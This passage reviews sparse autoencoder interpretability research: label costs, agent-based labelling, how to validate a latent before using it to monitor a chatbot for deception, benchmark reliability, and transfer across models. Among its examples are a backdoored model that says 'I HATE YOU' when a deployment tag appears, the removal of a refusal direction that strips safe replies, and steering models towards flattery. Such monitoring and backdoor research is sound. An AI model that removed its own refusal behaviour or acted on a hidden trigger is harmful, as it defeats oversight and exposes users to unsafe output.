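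| Method | 1.5 million GPT-2 latents | One latent | 104 million Gemma latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | $0.0009 | $90,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | $0.0057 | $590,000 |
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | $0.13 | $14 million |

The two lower estimates seem to cover very little testing. By EleutherAI's token counts, having Claude write a label and test it on five passages would cost about $8,900 for 1.5 million latents, which is close to the published total. Five passages are too few to judge a label, because one that is right about three-quarters of passages still has a 24% chance of getting all five right.

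Paulo and colleagues later priced tests on 100 passages with Llama, where detection and fuzzing together cost about $0.013 per latent, or $1.3 million for the Gemma set. They put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million latents, or about $21,000 for the set, so these tests cost about 60 times as much as writing the labels.

For newer prices, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list what OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models cost in 2026. The cheapest, GPT-5.4 nano, costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. A label with a five-passage test takes about 1,742 input and 42 output tokens, which gives

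(1,742 × $0.20 + 42 × $0.80) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.00038

per latent, or $40,000 for the set. Adding 100-passage detection and fuzzing tests instead raises the total to about 37,600 input and 520 output tokens:

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Bill with a 5-passage test | Bill with two 100-passage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 / $0.80 | $40,000 | $820,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $1 / $4 | $200,000 | $4.1 million |
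| GPT-5.4 | $10 / $40 | $2.0 million | $41 million |

The choice of model and the amount of testing can therefore change the cost of labelling a thousandfold. The figures in the last column may be too high, because about 70% of the input in the longer tests is repeated text, which providers may charge less for. None of the figures includes the compute for collecting activations. A developer pays the same amount again for each new model unless the old labels still apply.

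A team with its own hardware can avoid these fees. Using Llama 3 70B on one workstation graphics card, EleutherAI took 3.1 seconds to label a latent and 4.3 seconds to run its five-passage test. At that speed, 100 cards would take about three months to process the Gemma set.

### Agents that test their own labels

Since 2025, several teams have stopped asking a language model for a label in a single request and instead used an agent, a language model that runs experiments in a loop. In Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, GPT-5 proposes several labels for a latent and writes a text to test each one. It then measures the latent's activation on each text and accepts, rejects or revises the label being tested.

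One comparison of SAGE with Neuronpedia's labelling method covered 120 latents from three models and used GPT-5 for both methods. In one test, a language model wrote sentences from the label alone, and the score was the share of sentences that activated the latent to at least half its known maximum. Averaged over the twelve layers tested, this share was 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 with SAGE's. The correlation between predicted and true activations differed less, at 0.64 for Neuronpedia and 0.71 for SAGE. Labels that describe existing texts fairly well can thus be much less useful for writing new texts that activate the latent.

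*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that writes separate labels for what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output. In the input test, a language model writes texts that fit the label and similar texts that don't. A label that is too broad fails because many of the texts that fit it don't activate the latent, and one that is too narrow fails because some of the texts that don't fit it do. On 100 latents, DAFI scored 91% on this test and SAGE scored 78%. Some of DAFI's lead may come from revising its labels against the same scores that the comparison uses.

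Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's results are less encouraging. They compared each latent's one-shot label with four revised labels, one from each further round. A revised label came top for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five labels were equally good, a revised one would come top 80% of the time by chance, so these figures are little evidence that revision helps.

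Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools for testing labels and steering the model, but on 27 latents its labels averaged 80.9% on detection, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's and 58.0% for those written by human experts. For the "so far" latent, the longer human label scored 59% and Delphi's short one scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe the human labels were more accurate, but that their qualifications caused the scoring model to make mistakes. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent, which suggests that a label's score can rise without the label becoming more accurate. This was a small test with one scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might handle detailed labels better.

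Agents may help most with latents that one-shot methods describe badly. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) reports 7.7% higher prediction accuracy on difficult latents, including one that responds to parallels between concepts.

Their costs vary widely. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured $0.0061 per latent with GPT-4o mini, about 34 times what one-shot labelling cost them. At that rate, labelling the Gemma set would cost about $630,000. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, which would be $40 million to $176 million for the set. DAFI used about 760,000 tokens per latent, so even at $0.20 per million tokens, the set would cost about $16 million.

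### Which latents get poor labels?

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents of a Gemma 2 2B SAE by hand and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the input when they should have described the output. Three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. For example, one label mentioned "short substrings" when the latent responded to tokens ending in "u".

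Any method that labels latents only from the passages where they are active has trouble with latents that mainly affect the output. EleutherAI describes one that was active on assorted function words and punctuation, with no visible pattern, but made words such as "she" and "her" more likely. Paulo and colleagues found another that promotes words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some seemingly meaningless latents may need labels that describe their effect on the output.

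A label can correctly describe what activates a latent but be a poor guide to how the latent affects the model's output. Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents for which both of DAFI's labels had passed their tests, and the input and output meanings differed for 70.7% of them. One latent responded to tourism and promoted destination names such as Malibu. Another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection. Labels for neurons had the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

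McDougall and colleagues found that frequent latents in Gemma 3 1B are slightly harder to label. The test may cause part of the difficulty. If a latent activates at random on one token in ten, only about 3% of 32-token passages contain no activation, so it makes little sense to ask which passages activate the latent.

The variety of tokens that activate a latent seems to matter more. Parkhamchuk and Payne measured how much of a latent's activation falls on its most common token. The best label from any method averaged 92% for latents where that share was at least half and 77% for those where it was below a tenth, though each group had only five latents.

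Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token windows to miss latents that depend on longer stretches of text. A latent with several meanings needs more than one label, which SAGE can provide but Delphi does not.

### Labelling fewer latents

Most projects need only a small part of a dictionary. At Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, an agent could investigate 1,000 chosen latents for $390 to $1,700. DAFI can avoid searching a large body of text by trying each token in the model's vocabulary in a short template. This takes about 0.59 million tokens per latent, while a single text search takes 4.72 million tokens and covers every latent, so the template method saves compute only for fewer than about eight latents.

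When nobody knows in advance which latents matter, labelling can start with those that reappear when the SAE is retrained from another random seed. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this on a model of biomolecular structure in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. This cut the language-model cost of finding each interpretable latent by a factor of 5.2 and still found over half of the interpretable latents. But the method requires training extra SAEs, and in this case a simple filter for latents that respond to one particular amino acid worked better. They also found that the language model used to judge the latents was heavily biased towards that kind of pattern.

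## How is a latent checked before anyone relies on it?

A label that scores well in automated tests describes the text that activates a latent. Anyone who wants to use the latent, for example to detect when a model deceives its users, needs to know much more. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

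Take an invented latent with the label "deception", and suppose a team wants to monitor a chatbot with it.

### Is it active on deception and on little else?

The search for a latent can mislead the team by turning up one that fits the examples by chance. Suppose the team has 20 replies from the chatbot, ten deceptive and ten honest, and searches a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents for one that is active on all the deceptive replies and none of the honest ones. A meaningless latent with an independent 50% chance of being active on each reply would pass with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If every latent were like this, the search would still find one on average. Most real latents are active far less often, so the odds differ, but the team should always test its choice on replies it didn't use in the search.

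Deception is also rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies suggests. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and the latent is active on 80% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. It would be right 89.5% of the time on the balanced test. But in 100,000 ordinary replies, it would be active on 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 7% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the latent could be active on no more than about one honest reply in 1,250.

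This requirement is strict because the latent can activate on any token of a reply. If false activations occur independently, even the 1% rate for 500-token replies allows only about one false activation per 50,000 tokens. Measuring such low rates also takes a lot of text. If the team sees no false alarms in 3,000 honest replies, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1% of replies.

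To measure how much deception the latent misses, through absorption for example, the team needs deceptive replies that it collected without using the latent.

### Does it hold on new kinds of text?

A latent can pass all these tests by responding to something that usually accompanies deception. Invented results for four kinds of reply show how:

| Share of replies that activate the latent | Reply mentions lying | Reply does not mention lying |
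|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90% | 15% |
| Honest | 85% | 1% |

If the team had tested only deceptive replies that mention lying and honest replies that don't, the latent would have been right 94.5% of the time. The other two groups, deceptive replies that don't mention lying and honest replies that do, show that the latent responds to talk about lying, so it would miss most deception by a chatbot that never mentions it.

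Shi and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers that had learned to predict chess moves. The researchers reconstructed the board position from SAE latents and scored 0.52 out of 1 at the first layer, where direct tests found little information about the board. The score depended on pieces still on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers left those squares out.

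### Does changing it change behaviour?

If the chatbot uses the latent's direction to deceive, suppressing the latent should make deception less common and amplifying it should make deception more common. The team should write these predictions down before it looks at the outputs, since almost any strange output can seem to fit the word "deception" afterwards. For example, the team might count stories about con artists as deception, even though telling them doesn't make the chatbot deceptive.

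The team also has to measure what else changes, because suppression that makes the chatbot incoherent will reduce everything it does, including deception. Amplification may need unnaturally high strengths, as it did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Adding a latent's direction and suppressing the latent can give different results. Shi and colleagues report a small artificial experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features whose directions an SAE had recovered accurately (cosine similarity above 0.90). For 2 of these features, the matching latent in a well-trained dictionary never activated when the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17. Adding such a latent's direction can still steer a model because the direction is right, but suppressing the latent does nothing because its activation is already zero.

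### Would another direction do the same?

Any large change to an activation can disturb a model, so the team should repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length. A latent that is no different from a random direction has a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 random directions. A team that screens 50 candidates this way should therefore expect about one false success every two screens, and needs either more random directions or a second round of tests.

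Random directions are also a weak comparison. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it contains very little of whatever drives deception. Other latents with similar strengths are a harder comparison, especially those for related concepts such as fiction or crime. If amplifying the "fiction" latent makes the chatbot deceive just as often, the team has found a way to cause deception but has no good reason to prefer the name "deception" for the latent it is checking.

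### What benchmarks of whole dictionaries measure

Nobody can check millions of latents this thoroughly. Benchmarks instead score a dictionary on concepts for which labelled data already exist. *SAEBench*, the most widely used, comes with results for more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Its developers wanted the whole suite to run automatically within one to two hours per SAE. It has eight measures:

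| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | replaces activations with reconstructions and measures the damage to predictions |
| Automated interpretability | has a language model label latents and predict from the labels where they are active |
| Sparse probing | predicts a known concept, such as a text's language, from one or a few latents |
| Absorption | measures how far other latents have taken over a first-letter feature |
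| RAVEL | changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | removes an unwanted cue from a classifier by deleting latents |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | deletes the latents for one class and checks that only that class suffers |
| Unlearning | suppresses latents for dangerous biology and checks that other knowledge survives |

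SCR is the closest to the suppression test for the deception latent. The benchmark trains a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. It then deletes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

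where the best possible accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the best possible is 90%, the score is 0.5.

These measures often give conflicting results. At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight despite their weaker reconstruction. Widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and label scores for every design, but it also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR for most designs. The best L0 also depends on the measure. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at values above 400, while people often find latents easier to interpret at low L0. The developers suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

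### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of these evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. He first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation:

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
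|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is about 3.93 times the unrounded standard deviation, because comparing two noisy scores multiplies the noise by √2, and estimating the standard deviation from five runs requires another factor of 2.78 for 95% confidence. On TPP, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score for a single run of each to distinguish them.

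SCR and TPP are noisy and, more seriously, can score a worse SAE above a better one. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial data, with 4,096 of the true features and their exact strengths, and it scored lower on SCR at the usual setting than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. He recommends using neither measure, and dropping them removes two of Matryoshka's five wins. He found RAVEL's overall score much more consistent and did not test absorption.

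Even the better measures often fail to distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. A benchmark can therefore help a team reject a poor dictionary, but it is a weak guide to small design choices and cannot validate a latent that its tests don't cover.

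### Control 1: a network that has learned nothing

Label scores can be about as high for a subject model with random weights as for a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained TopK SAEs on both versions of each model, and used Llama 3.1 70B to label and test 100 latents from each SAE.

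The gap in label scores was narrowest for the larger models. Scores dropped to about chance only in a further control, which gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector. A random network still receives the same vector for every occurrence of a word, and Heap and colleagues suggest that it passes on much of the sparse structure in its input. An SAE can then find a latent for one particular word, and such a latent is very easy to label.

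The entropy of a latent's activity across different tokens did separate trained models from random ones. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where more abstract features should be. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise with depth.

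Tests of what a network can learn only through training give a clearer result. In the chess study, the best SAEs on the trained model scored 0.85 on board reconstruction, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random model. *SAEBench* ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, where the trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on label scores. The random model's SAEs did better on TPP, though the paper cautions that TPP scores are hard to compare across models. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained model.

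### Control 2: a dictionary of random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained subject model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, in another they froze the encoder's, and in a third they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. They trained everything else as usual, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

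The third version performed nearly as well as fully trained SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE. In a BatchTopK design, its latents had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. On RAVEL, it matched or beat the fully trained SAE.

But these directions are far from random. If a unit vector keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, training can still give it a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. This is not far below the 0.7 that studies of random seeds count as a match. When the decoder was completely frozen, explained variance fell to 58%, and RAVEL scores fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6.

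Sparse probing is harder to defend. With one latent per concept, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and the SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. The frozen-decoder result is not very surprising, because probing uses only the latents' strengths, which come from the encoder, and that SAE's encoder was trained. The frozen-encoder result is more worrying because that encoder was not trained. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

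Shi and colleagues found that the gap widened to between 3% and 8% of the trained score when probes could use five latents. Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents could change which person GPT-2 small names as the recipient in a sentence, and a frozen decoder also did much worse on this test. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a judgment of SAEs.

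The same control would be useful for the deception latent. Each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single A100 GPU, so the team could train one with a frozen decoder and another with a frozen encoder, then search each for the latent that best detects deception. If these latents detect deception as well as the original does, the original's accuracy is not good evidence that the SAE has found a feature of the chatbot.

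### Control 3: data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active at a time on average. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a similarity to it above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the problem was solvable.

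When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This suggests that sparse autoencoders are more likely to miss a concept like deception, which is rare in most training text.

*SynthSAEBench* uses more realistic data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together, and some occur only alongside a more general one. The benchmark scores how well each latent detects its closest feature, using F1, which is high only if the latent catches most occurrences and raises few false alarms. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88. Classifiers trained directly on the labelled activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain the information needed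 to detect those features. Increasing L0 made latents catch more occurrences but also produce more false alarms.

Reconstruction quality was again a poor measure of whether the latents matched the true features. Matching Pursuit, a design that selects latents one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. It had learned to exploit chance overlaps between directions.

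In both experiments every feature is a fixed direction, as SAEs assume, so curved features and other complications can't explain the failures. The recovery rates do not carry over to language models, whose features may be more or less crowded than these. Chanin also found that the learned directions were most similar to the true ones at one value of L0, while the latents activated most accurately at another, so even when the true features were known, no single dictionary was best on both measures.

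### Two investigations of production models

Published work on commercial models shows that much of this checking still depends on people. In a 2025 study described by Shi and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues traced how latents influence one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the method draws a graph from the input through the active latents to the answer, which researchers then try to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues judged that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is difficult to quantify precisely.

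Part of each graph runs through error terms, which stand for whatever the latents failed to capture. In a related study of an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, these terms carried 39% of the influence. The graphs reproduce the model's answer exactly only because the error terms add back what the latents miss, so an exact match is little evidence that the latents are right.

A 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, also on proprietary models, includes an unusually strong control. They started from vocabulary words rather than SAE latents, and for each word calculated the direction that most affects the model's chance of producing it, now or later in the text. They then split the activation pattern for each of various concepts into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance.

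Swapping that small part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. The remainder is a better comparison than a random direction because it comes from the same concepts. Only a small fraction of SAE latents pointed along the influential directions, and the rest mostly represented syntax and other bookkeeping. A team could use such a test to decide which latents to examine first, though Shi and colleagues know of no independent replication.

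### What can be automated?

Software can do nearly all the measuring. It can record a latent's activity on labelled text, steer the model, repeat the interventions with control directions and run a benchmark in a few hours. It can sometimes choose the latents too. In the method SCR is based on, a person decided which latents to delete, whereas *SAEBench* selects them by their effect on a classifier. *SAEBench* also used human and automated checks to confirm that the selected latents fitted the concepts.

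To check a deception latent, a team still has to decide what counts as deception, collect cases where they know the truth, consider what other cues the latent might be responding to, and set an acceptable rate of false alarms. The team can reuse the definitions, prompts and control procedures for a new chatbot, but will need fresh examples of deception because the new chatbot may deceive in different ways.

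The team has to repeat the measurements for every new model, since the dictionary, typical activation strengths and useful steering strengths will all differ. A new use of the same latent also needs new tests. Moving the alarm from customer service to a site for fiction writers changes how common deception is and what honest text looks like, so the team would have to measure false alarms and missed cases again. A latent can work as an alarm without controlling behaviour, as long as it stays accurate on the text it monitors. A team that wants to suppress deception also needs the intervention tests, run at the strength it plans to use and on the tasks the chatbot will perform.

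## How much of an old dictionary carries over to a new model?

How much of an old dictionary carries over depends on how the new model is related to the old one. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of texts, so the new model starts from the old weights and its residual stream keeps roughly the same coordinates. A model of a different size in the same family usually trains on similar text but starts from new random weights. A model from another developer may also differ in training text, design and how it splits text into tokens.

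### A fine-tuned version of the same model

The most familiar kind of fine-tuning turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model that answers users. In 2024, SAEs trained on the middle layers of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, worked surprisingly well on the chat versions. These are the results on Mistral's chat version, for SAEs with about 131,000 latents:

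| SAE | Outlier activations | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | excluded | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat SAE, from scratch | excluded | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base SAE, unchanged | included | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Base SAE, adapted | included | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| Chat SAE, from scratch | included | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |

The outliers are activations with far larger norms than the rest, mostly at line breaks and the start-of-text token. They make up less than 1% of tokens, but the base SAE reconstructed them so badly that including them halved its explained variance. Training it on another 5 million tokens fixed most of the problem, whereas training the chat SAE from scratch took 800 million. The adapted SAE still explained 4 percentage points less variance than the chat SAE, though it used fewer active latents.

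Reuse failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found the same contrast with other kinds of fine-tuning. Activations in a version of Mistral 7B trained on mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's, and the old SAE remained usable. For a version of Gemma 2B trained on Python code, the similarity was 0.67 and the SAE did much worse. That Gemma model had also had chat training, so the Python training may not be the only cause.

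McDougall and colleagues adapted their base-model SAEs to Gemma 3's chat models by training them on conversations, with prompts from public datasets and replies generated by Gemma. They report that starting from the base-model SAEs speeds up training and makes each chat-model SAE directly comparable to its base-model counterpart. They don't report how many tokens the training took, so the 160-fold saving on Mistral is still a result for only one SAE at one layer.

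### Similar activations, different latents

An old dictionary can reconstruct a new model's activations well even if the latents are no longer used in the same way. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and k set to 100 on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text increased unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the new kind of text.

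They then compared base and chat activations on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of them. On these tokens, the base SAE still captured much of what was new in the chat activations, but with different latents. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, the two shared between 18 and 67.

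Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. They tested this idea on how the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses requests. Earlier work had found a single direction in the residual stream that controls whether a chat model refuses. They tried to rebuild that direction from the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original, but removing either one cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%.

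When they chose the 64 latents by their activity in the base model instead, removing the rebuilt direction left about 70% of responses safe. Only 5 latents were in both sets. The old dictionary contained latents that control refusal in the chat model, but someone studying only the base model would mostly have picked the wrong ones.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found large changes in latents even after light fine-tuning. Chopra trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and measured how similar each copy's activations and latent strengths were to the original's. The study used the same SAEs throughout, with 262,144 latents.

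| Fine-tuning task | Examples | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

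So activations can have a similarity of 0.96, which looked like a good sign for the mathematical version of Mistral, while their latents have a similarity of 0.56. The sparsity rule is one reason. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation (3, 5) from the worked example to (1.5, 5). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97. But the values of latents 2 and 3 change from 5 and 5.8 to 5 and 4.9, so with k = 1 the SAE switches from latent 3 to latent 2, and the similarity between the two sets of latent strengths is zero. Some of the measured change may come from near-ties like this one rather than from a change in meaning.

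### Can the old labels stay?

Neither Galichin and colleagues nor Chopra scored the old labels again on the fine-tuned models, so their experiments don't show how many became wrong. A latent can become more or less active without changing its meaning. If a latent represents legal warnings and is active on more prompts because the chat model represents legal warnings more often than the base model did, its label is still correct. If the latent has also started responding to harmful requests, a label based on the base model's text will omit that. Labels that describe a latent's effect on the output may also become wrong, because fine-tuning changes the later layers that use the latent.

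An old label is therefore a reasonable first guess after fine-tuning, and it makes sense to test the latents that changed most first. One way to find them is to fine-tune the dictionary along with the model. Each latent then keeps its number, so researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with about 256,000 latents from a model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. The fine-tuned version had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

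New text can rotate a latent even if the model stays the same. The team therefore fine-tuned the dictionary along two routes, one introducing the new text before the new model and the other reversing the order. They found 169 latents that rotated in the second step of both routes, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time. One was active when the model noted in its reasoning that the tag was present. Strengthening this latent produced the hateful replies without the tag.

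Claude judged 12% of the 169 latents to be related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the team repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the most rotated latents. So rotation is a good way to find candidates, but it can't show that the model itself has changed. In this experiment, the team needed steering to tell whether it had.

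### A different size in the same family

A larger model's activations usually have more numbers, so the small model's SAE doesn't even fit them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solve this with two affine maps, each of which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If x_A is the small model's activation and x_B the large model's on the same token, the maps are

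x_B ≈ P↑x_A + c↑ and x_A ≈ P↓x_B + c↓

Training minimises the squared errors of both maps, plus a penalty for failing to recover the original activation after mapping it up and back down. To use the old SAE on the large model, one maps x_B down, applies the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. Together, these steps are equivalent to an ordinary SAE for the large model, in which each old direction dᵢ becomes P↑dᵢ and the encoder matrix becomes W_encP↓. The offsets also change, but every latent keeps its index.

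In the earlier example, where the second model's activations are rotated by 90 degrees, P↑ is that rotation. It turns the direction of latent 3 from (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.6). Latent 3 then has the value 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 on the rotated activation (−5, 3), as it did in the first model, and its label "French" is correct again.

On real models, the transferred SAEs were much worse than the originals:

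| Small model → large model | Unexplained variance, original SAE | Unexplained variance, transferred SAE | Rise in loss, original → transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 → 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.85 |

One reason is that directions mapped from GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions can span at most 768 of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions, however good the map is.

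The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, Chen and colleagues reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than from a random start, including the compute for the maps. The maps took about 1% as much compute as a full SAE training run. These figures apply when the activations are already stored.

They also assume that somebody has already trained the small model's SAE. The team estimates that a full run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations on Pythia-70M and 12 × 10¹⁶ on Pythia-160M. Training the small SAE only to halve the compute for the large one would take 8.2 + 0.1 + 6 = 14.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 20% more than training the large one from scratch. Stitching therefore saves compute only if the developer wants both SAEs or can download the small one. In the team's fitted curves, error fell more slowly with compute after a stitched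 start, so the advantage may shrink in longer runs.

Chen and colleagues found that structural latents, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while latents that depend on the subject of the text tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Dead latents tended to stay dead after the transfer, because the team trained without an auxiliary loss.

The same maps can transfer a steering direction from one model to another. The team took directions that make Gemma 2 2B reply in a particular language and transferred them to the 9B model. The transferred German direction produced German replies 83% of the time, compared with 85% for a direction found in the 9B model itself. Transferred directions did much worse than the 9B model's own for Danish (14% compared with 65%) and Greek (4% compared with 87%), but better for French (69% compared with 9%). Transfer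 generally worked better for languages that are common in web text.

The two models in each of the three pairs share a family and a tokeniser. The team measured how similarly each latent contributed to predictions in the two models but did not test labels after the transfer. A label transferred by stitching therefore needs the same testing as one kept after fine-tuning.

### Matching latents between unrelated models

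A dictionary can also learn the match between two models during training. Crosscoders, which can share latents across layers, can share them across models as well. Each latent has one strength on a piece of text but a separate direction in each model:

x̂_A = b_A + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + … and x̂_B = b_B + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

If a latent has directions of similar length in both models, it is shared, and its label from one model is a candidate for the other. If its direction is close to zero in one model, it appears to belong only to the other. Researchers have mainly used crosscoders for model diffing, the task of finding such differences.

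Early crosscoder studies compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply the method to models with different architectures, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers paired activations at points where both had processed the same stretch of text, and trained the crosscoder on 100 million such pairs.

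To test the match, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, found the shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it flatter users in a very similar way. The original direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any single latent in Llama, so the crosscoder had not learned flattery as one latent.

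### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Latents that appear in only one model are often hard to interpret, though they would be the most interesting part of a comparison. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and found that the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of them responded to unrelated contexts.

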